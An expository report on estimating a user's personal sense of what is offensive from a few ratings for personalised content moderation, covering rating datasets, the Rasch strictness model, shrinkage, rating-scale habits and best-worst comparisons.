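# Inferring what a user finds offensive from a few ratings, and when the inference misleads

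## What is inferred, and from what data

Personalised moderation fits a content filter to one person's sense of what is offensive, whereas ordinary moderation applies one rule to everybody. The system has to estimate that sense from the evidence the person supplies, which for most people is only a few ratings or reports and perhaps a slider setting. The estimate is useful only if it predicts what the same person will find offensive later.

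Suppose a user has rated four posts. She called a joke about a church and a sexual remark about an actress offensive, but not a string of swearing at a referee or a sneer at a politician. The fifth post is a sneer at a politician's religion, with some swearing. Her ratings have several possible explanations. She may be fairly strict about everything, meaning that she calls texts offensive more readily than other people judging the same texts, in which case she will probably object to the fifth post. She may mind religious jokes in particular, in which case she almost certainly will. Or she may mind only sexual remarks, and have rated the church joke in a bad mood. Four ratings are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but the system must still show the post or hide it.

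A rater is a person who judges whether texts are offensive. In most studies, raters are paid workers who stand in for users like her. Her profile is whatever the system stores about her sense of offence, from a single number to all her past ratings. Her four ratings are explicit feedback because she gave them when asked. If the system instead took her scrolling past a post as approval, it would be using implicit feedback, a judgment she never stated and may never have made. The system faces a cold start when it must begin acting for her with little or no data.

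Researchers test a profile by building it from some of a person's ratings and using it to predict the rest. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 prediction algorithms on 46 rating datasets this way, training on 95% of the ratings and testing on 5%. Every rater had at least one rating in the training data, so the test did not include anyone new to the model. The split was random, so the test ratings were not necessarily made later than the training ratings.

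Macro F1 is a common score for these predictions. For the offensive class, precision (P) is the share of texts the model called offensive that the person also called offensive, and recall (R) is the share of the person's offensive texts that the model caught. F1 is then 2PR/(P + R), and macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the offensive and inoffensive classes. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) uses macro F1 so that each class counts equally. This matters when one class is much rarer than the other, as in the Wikipedia ratings used in *Controversy and Conformity* (Kanclerz, Figas and colleagues, 2021), where raters marked 18.3% of what they read as aggressive. A model that never predicts aggression is right 81.7% of the time on these ratings, but its F1 is about 0.90 for the non-aggressive class and 0 for the aggressive one,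 which gives a macro F1 of 0.45.

### Offensive, unwanted, or not to be allowed

People give different answers to "Is this offensive?", "Do I want to see it?" and "Should it be allowed online?", even though the questions sound similar. A profile built from answers to one question can therefore be bad at predicting answers to another.

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest direct comparison, a survey of 17,280 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Each participant read twenty comments and said how toxic they personally found each one, whether it was a type of comment they would want to see, and whether it should be allowed online. For the last two questions, they could also answer that it depended on the context.

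Of the comments that participants rated at least slightly toxic, they would personally not want to see only 37%. So a filter that hid everything its user called toxic would mostly be hiding things the user had not asked to be spared. (Part of this is down to the low bar. "Slightly toxic" takes in a good deal of ordinary rudeness.)

Wanting a comment hidden from oneself and wanting it removed for everyone are more closely related. When participants wanted a comment filtered from their own view, 70% of the time they also thought it should not be allowed online, and Kumar and colleagues concluded that there was no strong distinction between the two. That seems too quick, at least for anyone building a profile, because the other 30% of cases is a lot of error to accept before making any predictions. The question about removal also gives no information about what offends the 30% of participants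 who would never remove any comment, a tenth of whom had rated at least one comment "extremely toxic". A system given only their views on removal would classify them as people whom nothing offends.

Survey experiments show the same pattern. In *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media* (Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues, 2024), American adults saw posts attacking one of several groups and chose the best description of the language. Only 9% of those who saw an uncivil post, and 17% of those who saw an intolerant one, chose "civil". Yet only about 11% wanted the platform to remove such posts when the target was LGBTQ people, the group whose protection drew the most support. When a post threatened violence against the same group, nearly 25% wanted it removed and another 27% wanted the account suspended.

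People's answers about what should be allowed also reflect their views on free speech, so two people could be equally disgusted by a post and still answer differently. In *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026) showed 13,475 people in ten countries a dehumanising post that called its targets "filthy animals". The share who wanted the post removed or the account suspended was 72.4% overall, 56.1% in the United States and 82.1% in France. Before seeing the post, participants had placed themselves on a scale between free speech and protection from harm, and their placement predicted their answer in every country. The gap between people near the two ends of the scale ranged from 11 percentage points in Slovakia to 30 in Sweden and the United States.

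People's answers also depend on what would be done about the content. In *User Attitudes to Content Moderation in Web Search* (2023), 85% of respondents supported a notice on offensive search results, but they split 43% to 41% on removal. A personal filter should predict whether this person wants to see this post. *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (2023) cites a survey in which 52.4% of participants preferred a personal setting to platform-wide moderation of hate speech. Most raters, however, were asked some version of "is this offensive?", so even a model that predicted their ratings perfectly would still have to infer whether they want to see the post.

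### Why anyone predicts individuals

People often disagree about what is offensive, so a filter needs a profile of each user to suit everyone. In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, five people rated each comment on a five-step scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic", and all five gave the same answer on only 15% of comments.

Even the 15% figure overstates how much raters agreed about offensive material, because nearly all the unanimous comments were ones that all five raters found harmless. The median rating was "not at all toxic" for 53% of the comments, and raters were unanimous on 28% of those, which is 15% of the whole dataset. Raters disagreed about the rest. For example, one tweet mocked somebody as a weirdo who makes memes all day. Two raters found it very toxic, one moderately, one slightly and one not at all, so a shared filter would be wrong for some of them whether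 it removed the tweet or kept it. The spread was wider still on 7.5% of comments, where ratings clustered towards opposite ends of the scale.

These figures overstate how often people would disagree about an ordinary feed, because Kumar and colleagues deliberately included many comments that raters were likely to disagree about. They scored candidate comments with Perspective, a Google Jigsaw classifier that estimates from 0 to 1 how likely readers are to find a text toxic, and ran a pilot to see which scores produced the most disagreement. Agreement was 90% for the lowest scores and about 65% to 68% for scores between 0.5 and 0.8. They then drew half of the final dataset from the 0.5 to 0.8 range. Requiring five people to give identical answers on a five-step scale is also a strict standard, since one "slightly" among four "not at all" answers breaks the unanimity. Still, a dataset with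 many contested posts is a fair place to test a personal filter, because those are the posts where it can be useful.

Disagreement alone does not justify a profile, though. Five people can differ because each has a stable sense of what is offensive or because each answers partly at random, and one round of ratings looks much the same in either case. A profile can capture only the stable differences. Some of the differences in this survey were clearly stable, since ratings varied with people's backgrounds and experience of harassment, and tuning a classifier's threshold to each participant made it more accurate. How much of the disagreement is stable is harder to say and depends heavily on the data available for each person.

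### Three datasets

Much of the evidence comes from three English-language collections: the survey by Kumar and colleagues; Wikipedia Talk Labels, a family of ratings of Wikipedia discussion comments; and Measuring Hate Speech, a University of California, Berkeley collection of social media comments. The last two are still in use and were among the 46 datasets that Lowmanstone and colleagues tested in 2026.

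| Dataset | What raters judged | Comments | Raters | Ratings per rater | Ratings per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia Talk Labels: Aggression | Aggressive to friendly, from −3 to 3 | 115,864 | 4,053 | 337 on average | about 12 |
| Kumar and colleagues | How toxic the rater personally finds it, five steps | 107,620 | 17,280 | 20 per survey | 5 |
| Measuring Hate Speech, public release | Ten scales, such as insult and dehumanisation | 39,565 | 7,912 | about 17 on average | about 3 |

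Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) introduced the Wikipedia labels in *Ex Machina* to measure personal attacks across the whole site. Their raters judged whether a comment contained a personal attack or harassment, a question more about the comment than about the reader. The companion datasets are similar. According to *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, the toxicity set records whether a comment is a toxic or a healthy contribution.

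Wulczyn and colleagues also took sensible steps that reduced the personal variation a profile needs. They tried several wordings of the question and kept the one that produced the most agreement. They dropped raters who scored under 70% on test questions with preset answers, about 2% of the pool. They also deleted the labels where one worker had marked the same comment as both an attack and not an attack, which removed rare evidence of people disagreeing with themselves. Agreement was still only 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, so people clearly differed even over a question chosen to reduce disagreement.

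The strength of these data is the number of ratings per person. With hundreds of ratings from one person, a researcher can give a model four of them and check its predictions against the rest. Kanclerz and colleagues kept only raters who had at least 140 ratings and had called something aggressive in the portion of their ratings set aside for learning about them. That left 2,450 people with an average of 495 ratings each. The test population therefore consists of unusually active raters and excludes anyone who found nothing aggressive in that portion, although a real filter will have to serve such people too.

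The Kumar data, by contrast, cover many people but include little about each. In the sample that Orlikowski and colleagues drew, 5,002 raters had each given between 20 and 120 ratings, with a mean of 22. Raters were asked how toxic they *personally* found each comment, which is closer to what a filter needs, but "toxic" does not mean quite the same as "offensive". When Kumar and colleagues piloted the terms, 9% to 11% of people asked about "toxic" comments mentioned being unconstructive or off-topic, compared with 3% of those asked about "offensive" ones.

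The same five people rated all twenty comments in a set, so a participant who took the survey once can be compared with only four others. If she called more comments toxic than they did, she may be strict, or the other four may be lenient.

The Berkeley collection addresses this problem. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, gave each rater 26 comments, ranging from supportive to violently hateful. Six came from a shared reference set, and they assigned the other twenty so that overlaps linked all the raters into one network. This design lets a statistical model place all the raters on a common scale of strictness. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes how an estimate of a rater's strictness can help predict that rater's labels. The public release is smaller than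 the original collection of 50,070 comments and 11,143 raters. The *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech* lists 135,556 rows, each holding one person's ten answers about one comment.

Kennedy and colleagues removed raters whose labels seemed to be of poor quality, partly by checking how well their answers fitted the model. Careless raters fit badly, but a careful rater who is lenient about insults and severe about religion might too. The cleaning may therefore have removed some of the people whose judgments a single strictness number can't describe.

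### What paid raters can stand in for

Paid raters give researchers explicit judgments of the same text from several people, and enough judgments from each person to hold some back for testing. Real users almost never provide this. With these data, researchers can measure how widely people differ and test whether a few of a person's answers predict the rest, which is most of what a first study of the inference problem needs.

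Workers hired to rate comments are imperfect stand-ins for users with a feed. Kumar and colleagues showed comments without the surrounding conversation, and warn that raters may have missed sarcasm or might have reacted differently if they had known the target. Their raters all lived in the United States, as did those of Kennedy and colleagues. Among the ten national samples that Theocharis and colleagues compared, Americans were the least inclined to want strict moderation. Rating a comment "extremely toxic" also didn't reduce how many similar comments a worker would see later, so workers had no reason to think about what a filter would remove.

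A rating is also weak evidence of how the person who gave it would behave on a platform. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users. In one, filtering cut views of offensive posts by 95%. Neither trial found a significant change in how often people visited, how much they read or how much they posted. People may well have been glad to see fewer offensive posts without changing how they used the platform.

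The most serious gap is in time, because each person's ratings come from one short session, while a user's profile must still be accurate a month later. The median participant finished the survey by Kumar and colleagues in 13 minutes, and the one by Kennedy and colleagues in 49. When a model trained on part of such a session predicts the rest, the person's mood, fatigue and reading of the instructions have had almost no chance to change.

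## Theory: how much a few ratings can reveal

The smallest useful profile is a single number for strictness, which a simple statistical model connects to a person's flags. The model describes a best case, in which people differ only in strictness, their strictness never changes, and the system already knows how offensive every text is. Even then, four ratings leave a lot of doubt about how strict a person is.

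### Strictness and item severity

The model gives every text a number *b* for its item severity, meaning how offensive it is on a scale common to all raters. It gives every person a number *s* for strictness. The higher the sum of the two, the likelier the person is to flag the text. Since the sum can be any number and a probability has to lie between 0 and 1, the model passes the sum through the logistic function:

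P(flag) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *s*))

A sum of 0 gives a 50% chance of a flag. Each extra point, which statisticians call a logit, multiplies the odds (the chance of a flag divided by the chance of no flag) by about 2.7. If the average user has a strictness of 0, that user is as likely as not to flag a text of severity 0, which makes it a contested item.

| Item severity | Lenient user (*s* = −1) | Average user (*s* = 0) | Strict user (*s* = 1) |
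|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 5% | 12% | 27% |
| 0 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| 4 | 95% | 98% | 99% |

These percentages build some chance into every answer. How much real people waver is a question for repeat-rating experiments.

The model comes from educational testing, where Georg Rasch used it in 1960 to relate a pupil's chance of answering a question correctly to the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) applies the same model to 857 people who labelled posts as hateful or not. No label counted as correct, so the paper calls the ability score a "tendency" to see hate speech.

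### The Rasch model for hate speech ratings

The Berkeley raters answered ten questions about each comment, most of them with five possible answers. To analyse these ratings, Kennedy and colleagues used a many-facet Rasch model, which has a separate term for each thing that affects an answer:

log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ

Here p_k is the probability that a rater chooses answer *k*, such as "strongly agree", and p_(k−1) is the probability of the answer just below it, such as "agree". The left side is therefore the log odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers. On the right side:

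- θ is the comment's hate speech score, which plays the part of item severity.
- δ is the difficulty of the question, or how hateful a comment must be before raters give it a high answer.
- α describes the rater.
- τ is the difficulty of the step from answer *k* − 1 to answer *k*.

The estimates of δ were in a sensible order. They run from −2.62 for the question about negative sentiment to 3.11 for the one about calls for genocide in the first version of the paper, *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020).

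Papers call α the rater's "severity", but a rater with a higher α is more *lenient* in the ordinary sense and flags less, because the minus sign in front of α makes hateful answers less likely as α rises. The name comes from exam marking, where a severe marker gives low scores. Thomas Eckes sets out the same equation for essays in the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009), and remarks that one could just as well define the term as leniency and reverse its sign. A low score counts against an essay but in favour of a comment suspected of hate speech, so the harsh marker corresponds to the lenient moderator. Even specialists confuse the two, as in a caption in Sachdeva and Boudol's *Rating the Raters* (2026) that describes a language model as becoming "a stricter rater" when its α rises and it flags less. In this report, strictness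 means −α.

For a single yes-or-no question, the Rasch model is the same as the simple one, with *b* = θ − δ − τ and *s* = −α. Take a comment telling a "useless immigrant" to learn the language, which Kennedy and colleagues scored at 1.18. Their question about dehumanisation has a difficulty of 0.61. If it is a yes-or-no question with τ at 0, a rater with α = 0 has log odds of 1.18 − 0.61 = 0.57, or a 64% chance of saying yes. That falls to 39% for a rater with α = 1 and rises to 83% for one with α = −1. Sachdeva and Boudol discuss what appears to be the same comment, and report that 65.2% of human raters called it dehumanising. (The closeness is partly luck, because the two papers fitted the scale separately.)

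Sachdeva and Boudol also placed nine language models on the human scale, and all nine had a lower α than the median human rater. The estimates ran from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. For a rater at −1.27, the odds of giving the more hateful answer are about 3.6 times those for a rater at 0. A filter that took its default labels from one of these models would start out too strict for most of the human raters.

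### What four ratings say about one user

Suppose a user in the simple model has rated four contested items, all of severity 0, and flagged three. The value of *s* that best fits her answers gives a 75% chance of a flag, so it is log(0.75/0.25), or 1.10, with a standard error of 1/√(4 × 0.75 × 0.25), or 1.15. The 95% range therefore runs from about −1.2 to 3.4, which includes both a user who flags about a quarter of contested items and one who flags nearly all of them.

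The system can do better by using what it knows about people in general. Suppose strictness across all users follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This is the prior, the system's belief about her before she rates anything. The most probable strictness, given both the prior and her answers, then satisfies

3 − 4*p* = *s*

where *p* is the chance that a person of strictness *s* flags a contested item. The left side is the number of flags she gave minus the number such a person would be expected to give. At *s* = 0.5, *p* is 0.62 and the expected number is about 2.5, so the two sides match. The estimate is about 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1/√(4 × 0.62 × 0.38 + 1), or 0.72. The 95% range is now −0.9 to 1.9, which still includes plenty of lenient users. There is nearly a one-in-four chance that she is more lenient than average, despite having flagged three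 posts out of four.

The drop from 1.10 to 0.5 is called shrinkage, a pull towards the average that is stronger when the person's own data are weaker. Each source of evidence is weighted by one over its squared error, which is 0.75 for her ratings and 1 for the prior, so the population average counts for more than her ratings. This is reasonable because mildly strict people are far more common than very strict ones and quite often flag three items out of four.

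Shrinkage reduces the average error over all users but increases the error for unusual ones. If she had flagged all four items, her estimate would be only 1.04, the highest these items allow. A user with a strictness of 2, stricter than about 98% of people, would flag all four 60% of the time and get that same estimate. Dropping the prior doesn't solve this, because flagging every item would then give an infinite estimate unless the analyst added another constraint. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* (Linacre, 2013) explains the same problem for perfect exam scores.

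The prior also usually comes from other people's ratings, so a profile built from four ratings largely reflects how other people rated. If strictness varied twice as much across users, with a standard deviation of 2, the same four answers would give an estimate of 0.84.

A user who has rated nothing has a 50% chance of flagging the next contested item. For this user the chance is about 62%, so a filter that hid the item would be wrong 38% of the time instead of 50%. Her 95% range for strictness corresponds to a 29% to 87% chance of a flag.

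### Contested items carry the most information

Now suppose the four texts had a severity of 4, as explicit threats would. About nine users in ten would flag all of them. For a user who did, the estimate would move from 0 to 0.07 and its standard deviation from 1 to 0.97. The system would learn almost nothing about her, because nearly all users, lenient or strict, would have given the same answers.

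A surprising answer would be more informative. If she left one of the four unflagged, her estimate would fall to −0.84. But few users give such an answer, and a careless click looks the same as leniency, so it would be rash to build a profile on such an answer.

The standard measure of how much an answer reveals about strictness is its information, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the person's chance of flagging the text. For an average user, this is 0.25 at severity 0 and about 0.018 at severity 4, so one contested text at severity 0 reveals as much as about fourteen texts at severity 4. Information is highest when the person's *own* chance of flagging is 50%. For someone with a strictness of 2, the best texts are those of severity −2, which an average user flags only 12% of the time. Contested texts are the best opening questions because there is no evidence yet that the user is unusually strict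 or lenient. After a few answers, the system could pick texts closer to the user's own borderline, but held-out tests have to show whether this helps with real raters.

Even ideal questions reduce the uncertainty slowly. The table below assumes that every text is perfectly contested and that the user is average, which is the most favourable case for the system.

| Ratings | Standard deviation of strictness | 95% range for the chance of flagging a contested item |
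|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 12% to 88% |
| 4 | 0.71 | 20% to 80% |
| 12 | 0.50 | 27% to 73% |
| 20 | 0.41 | 31% to 69% |
| 60 | 0.25 | 38% to 62% |

Kennedy and colleagues report a reliability of 94% for their estimates of rater strictness, so 94% of the variation in the estimates reflects real differences between raters and the rest is error. In the simple model, four contested ratings give a reliability of 50%, and about 60 give 94%. The Berkeley raters each judged 26 comments on up to ten questions, so they gave far more than four answers.

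The 94% is probably somewhat too high, because the model treats a rater's ten answers about one comment as independent evidence, when someone who misread the comment would get several of them wrong together. Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring reliability more accurately with a "rater bundle" model, which allows for such dependence. Even with an exact measure of a person's strictness, a system could do no better than chance on the texts at her borderline, so a reliability of 94% doesn't mean that 94% of predictions will be right.

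### Telling strict raters from severe texts

So far we have assumed that the system is given the severity of every text. In practice it usually has to estimate both severity and strictness from the same ratings, and this can be impossible no matter how many ratings there are.

Suppose one group of raters flags 60% of its comments, and another group, judging entirely different comments, flags 30%. The first group may be stricter, or its comments may be worse. The model can't distinguish these explanations. If we add 1 to the strictness of everyone in the first group and subtract 1 from the severity of every comment they judged, each sum *b* + *s* stays the same, and so does every predicted chance of a flag. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a manual page for the software that Kennedy and colleagues used, warns that the program will then report one of infinitely many solutions that fit equally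 well. Comparisons between the groups are therefore meaningless, though comparisons within each group remain sound.

The remedy is to link the groups by giving them something in common. If both groups rate some of the same texts, any difference in those ratings must come from the raters. A rater who judges texts from both sets also links them, by showing which set is worse. A few links can be enough. In the Council of Europe chapter, Eckes describes an essay exam with 18 markers, one of whom re-marked two essays from each colleague's pile. Without that marker, the other 17 would have split into three groups that nobody could compare.

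The Berkeley collection, with its shared reference comments, has much more overlap. The most-used reference comments received up to 1,200 ratings, and two points in the network of raters and comments were typically about four links apart.

Random assignment can substitute for shared texts or raters. If texts are assigned to raters at random, an analyst can assume that the groups are equally strict on average and attribute any remaining difference in their ratings to the texts. Linacre points out that this assumption is partly arbitrary and leaves some people at the mercy of "the luck of the draw". Luck matters a great deal in small groups, such as the five people who shared each set of comments in the survey by Kumar and colleagues. If strictness has a standard deviation of 1, the average strictness of five randomly chosen people has a standard deviation of 0.45, about as large as the estimate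 for the user with three flags out of four. Some of the sets do have raters in common, because some people took the survey more than once.

The problem is harder on a live platform, because people choose whom to follow instead of being assigned posts at random. A user who flags one post in ten may be lenient, or may mostly read forums with little offensive content, such as gardening forums. Showing every new user a few of the same contested items would solve the linking problem and provide the most informative ratings.

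### What the model assumes about people

In the simple model, a person's estimated strictness depends only on how many texts she flagged, provided the texts are the same. In the probability of her whole set of answers, *s* is multiplied by her total number of flags and otherwise appears only in terms that are identical for every possible set of answers. Statisticians call the total a sufficient statistic. The user who flagged the church joke and the sexual remark, but not the swearing or the sneer at a politician, therefore gets the same strictness estimate as someone who did the reverse, even though the two would probably disagree about the next religious joke.

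That follows from the assumption that offensiveness is one-dimensional, meaning that everyone ranks texts in the same order and differs only in how offensive a text must be before they flag it. The model also assumes that every text separates strict from lenient people equally sharply. The two-parameter model described in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) drops the second assumption by giving each item its own slope, or discrimination, so flags on some texts count for more than flags on others. It still describes each person with only one number, so it would not capture a particular dislike of religious jokes.

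Kennedy and colleagues rejected separate slopes for each text. When slopes differ, the curves for two texts cross, so one text is more offensive to strict people and the other to lenient people. They wanted a hate speech scale that ranks comments in the same order for everyone. That is a good reason to reject separate slopes when measuring comments, but a much weaker one for a personal filter, which is meant to find where a user departs from the common order.

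Sachdeva and Boudol make the current case for Rasch models. They argue that ordinary agreement scores mix up the effects of the comment, the question and the rater, whereas a Rasch model separates them and so shows where a measurement has gone wrong. They also follow the Rasch tradition in requiring the data to fit the model. When the fit is poor, the researcher should suspect the questions, the raters or the concept rather than make the model more flexible. Under this rule, badly fitting raters were removed from the Berkeley data, which a platform can't do with its users. Sachdeva and colleagues report that the removal also caught people whose answers were too predictable.

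The Rasch equation also assumes that all raters use the answer scale the same way, since the thresholds τ are the same for everyone. *VetScore* (2026) had annotators rate the potential harm of claims in answers to veterinary questions, and it relaxes this assumption by estimating a separate set of thresholds for each annotator. This can distinguish someone who sees little harm from someone who avoids the top of the scale, but it requires estimating several numbers per person instead of one.

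A model can allow for topics in the same way, by adding a term for each combination of person and topic. These terms are worth considering because analyses of rating data show that both people's scale habits and topics matter, but they need a lot of data. If the user's four ratings cover four unrelated topics, each topic has only one rating. A single flag on a contested item moves an estimate from 0 to 0.4 and reduces its standard deviation only from 1 to 0.9.

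## Analyses of rating data: scale habits and topics

A single strictness number can mislead because it may reflect how a person uses the rating scale rather than how offended she was, or because it may average over topics she feels differently about. Researchers have looked for both problems by comparing patterns in ratings they had already collected.

These patterns reflect more than personal standards. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) traces disagreement about toxicity to four sources: differences between raters, problems with the texts, unclear instructions and true randomness. Differences between raters include language skills and working patterns as well as personal standards, and a user's profile should keep only the personal standards.

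### Rating-scale habits

Suppose two people find a post equally offensive. On a scale from 1 ("not at all offensive") to 5 ("extremely offensive"), one answers 2 and the other answers 4. Neither is wrong, because nothing defines how much offence a 4 stands for.

Several habits produce such gaps. Some people favour the ends of a scale, while others stay near the midpoint. Yes-sayers tend to agree with any statement, so they rate posts higher when the statement is "this post is offensive". Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, point out that a scale with an odd number of steps lets people avoid taking a side by choosing the midpoint, whereas an even number forces them to pick one.

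The usual way to correct for people's different habits in using a rating scale is to subtract each person's average rating from all of their ratings. In this invented example, each of four posts offends all four people equally, and the people differ only in those habits.

| Habit | Ratings of the four posts | Average | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2 | −1, 0, 0, 1 |
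| Answers high | 3, 4, 4, 5 | 4 | −1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Uses only the ends | 1, 1, 1, 5 | 2 | −1, −1, −1, 3 |
| Stays near the midpoint | 2, 3, 3, 3 | 2.75 | −0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |

Subtraction corrects the ratings of the person who answers high, which now match those of the person with no habit. It doesn't help with the other two. Dividing by the spread of each person's ratings would bring the numbers closer together, but the person who uses only the ends gave the first three posts the same rating, and no arithmetic can recover differences she didn't record.

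Worse, subtraction removes strictness along with the habit. If the second person answered 3, 4, 4, 5 because she really was more offended, her numbers would be the same, and subtracting her average would make a strict user look average. The average also depends on which posts a user saw, so someone who gives a 5 to each of four explicit threats ends up with four zeros.

Including a few plainly harmless texts would help to separate a user's scale habits from real strictness. A person who gives a 3 to a weather report is probably showing a habit, since the report contains nothing to be strict about. But harmless texts reveal almost nothing else, and a new user may rate only four posts in all.

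Mishra and colleagues don't assume that scale habits are a shift or a stretch, because real habits often aren't. They assume only that a rater is no less likely to give a high score to a text she perceives as more severe. Using safe and unsafe labels from trained raters or the rest of the crowd as a reference, they check whether the share of unsafe items rises with her scores and whether she scores unsafe items higher than safe ones. These checks are reasonable for choosing raters but cause a problem for personal filters. A person with a consistent but unusual sense of offence will do badly on both, much as a careless rater would, even though she is the user who most needs a profile.

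Another remedy is to merge neighbouring answers so that the scale has fewer steps. Sachdeva and Boudol report that the Rasch analysis of the Berkeley data does this because raters did not use all the steps in an orderly way. Of the nine questions that offered five answers, only two keep all five. The questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide are each reduced to yes or no.

People differ in how readily they say yes to a yes-or-no question, even though it has no midpoint or extremes to favour. Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, had ten people judge whether each of the same 3,000 comments about immigration was racist. One rater said yes to 379 comments (13%) and another to 1,575 (53%). Since everyone read the same comments, the gap can't be due to which ones each rater happened to see. But we can't tell from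 the counts alone whether the second rater saw more racism or needed less of it before saying yes.

### Are answers comparable across groups?

If whole groups of people use a scale differently, a system that compares a user with the general population will misjudge everyone in some groups. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, tested for such differences by having 170 raters read one hateful post and one neutral one and respond to statements such as "This post encourages violence". Sang and Stanton discarded the statements that worked badly and kept 13, which measured five dimensions of hatefulness: violence, fear of a group, groundless accusation, moral violation and impact.

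They then fitted the same statistical model to two groups at once and forced more and more of it to be equal, checking at each step whether the fit became significantly worse. The steps were:

- **Loadings:** how strongly each answer follows the dimension it is meant to measure.
- **Intercepts:** what answer people give when they see the same amount of, say, violence in a post.
- **Error variances:** how widely answers scatter around what the model expects.

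The loadings (p = 0.36) and intercepts (p = 0.82) passed tests of equality between raters under and over 33, but the error variances clearly failed (p = 0.00003). Sang and Stanton found the same kind of failure when they split raters at the median on each of five personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. They concluded that item responses are not comparable across age and personality groups.

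For age, at least, the failure only concerns how noisy the answers are. The loadings and intercepts are equal, so the two groups' average scores are still comparable. But the same four ratings would be better evidence about a member of one group than about a member of the other, so a system should shrink their estimates by different amounts. Differences in intercepts would be more damaging. They did appear between more and less conscientious raters on the violence statements, but the result was barely significant (p = 0.047), and one such result among so many tests could easily be chance.

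The study is also small, given how much depends on it. Of the 170 raters, 143 were aged 18 to 33, so the older group had at most 27. And the test detects only habits that affect some statements more than others, so it misses the most obvious kind of yes-saying. A group that gave higher answers to *every* statement could pass all three steps, because the model would treat those answers as a sign that its members saw more hatefulness in the posts.

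*Who and What?* (2026) suggests that age also changes which words matter. Hateful words were not associated with larger differences in labelling among younger raters, but their influence on the labels grew with raters' age. If that holds generally, a single strictness adjustment for older users would be too large for some texts and too small for others.

### Best-worst comparison

A more radical solution is to replace ratings with best-worst comparisons, in which a person sees several texts, usually four, and picks the most and the least offensive. *Ruddit* (Hada, Sudhir and colleagues, 2021) used this method to score 6,000 Reddit comments.

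If a rater picks A as the most offensive of four comments, A, B, C and D, and D as the least, then A is worse than the other three, and B and C are both worse than D. Those two choices settle five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of B and C unknown. Each comment appeared in eight sets of four, and six people judged each set, which gave 48 judgments per comment. A comment's score is the share of judgments in which it was picked as the most offensive minus the share in which it was picked as the least, so it runs from −1 to 1.

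To check reliability, Hada and colleagues repeatedly split the judgments of each set into two random halves, scored all the comments from each half, and correlated the resulting scores. The correlation averaged 0.88, so the order of the comments is stable when different members of the crowd supply the judgments, though this figure does not measure how stable any one person's order would be.

Picking the worst of four comments involves no numbers, so a rater's preference for 5s or 3s can't affect the answer. Hada and colleagues also expect comparisons to reduce desensitisation. A rater who has just read several vile comments may find a moderately offensive one harmless, but she can still tell which of two comments is worse. They take this effect from earlier research and do not measure it. Sachdeva and Boudol measured an order effect in language models. Reversing the order of their ten questions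 made most of the nine models less likely to give hateful answers, and the change was significant for four of them. People may not react the same way.

The weakness of the method is that a ranking does not show where a person's limit lies. One user may find all four posts offensive and another none of them, yet both could pick the same worst and the same best. The simple model, which adds a text's severity *b* to a person's strictness *s*, makes the problem exact. When she compares two texts, what matters is the difference,

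(*b*₁ + *s*) − (*b*₂ + *s*) = *b*₁ − *b*₂

and her strictness cancels out. However many comparisons she makes, they contain no information about the one number that the simplest profile stores.

The Ruddit scores have the same limitation. Each judgment labels one comment "most offensive" and another "least offensive", so the scores average zero whether the collection comes from a knitting forum or a hate site. A score of 0 means a comment is in the middle of this collection, and someone must still decide which scores are too high to show.

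A filter could combine the two kinds of question. Once it has a user's ranking of seven posts, there are eight places where her limit could fall, and three yes-or-no questions are enough to find it if she answers consistently. The filter would ask about the middle post first, then the middle of whichever half remained, and so on. Ranking the posts takes many more questions. Hada and colleagues used two sets of four for every comment, so a personal ranking of twenty posts would take forty questions at that rate. The filter could use the crowd's ranking instead, but only if she ranks posts as other people do.

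### One sensitivity or several?

The user who flagged the church joke and the sexual remark may rank posts differently from other people. Psychologists have often measured readiness to take offence with a single score. *You're offended, I'm offended!* (Bernerth, 2020) defines a "proclivity to be offended" and measures it as one disposition. The scale in *Offense-Taking* (2006) has two components, how readily people take offence and how much it disrupts them, but it does not distinguish between topics.

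The ratings of Cucco and colleagues suggest that one severity scale is not enough, even within a single subject. Their model estimates the number of rater groups from the data and gives each group its own scale. It found two groups, whose severity scores across the 3,000 comments correlated at 0.60. The correlation would be perfect if everyone ranked the comments in the same order. Much of the disagreement was about politically charged language, which some raters saw as opinion and others as racism. Ten raters are too few to show how common each outlook is. The 0.60 also compares how two groups order the same comments, so it doesn't show how one person's sensitivities to two topics are related.

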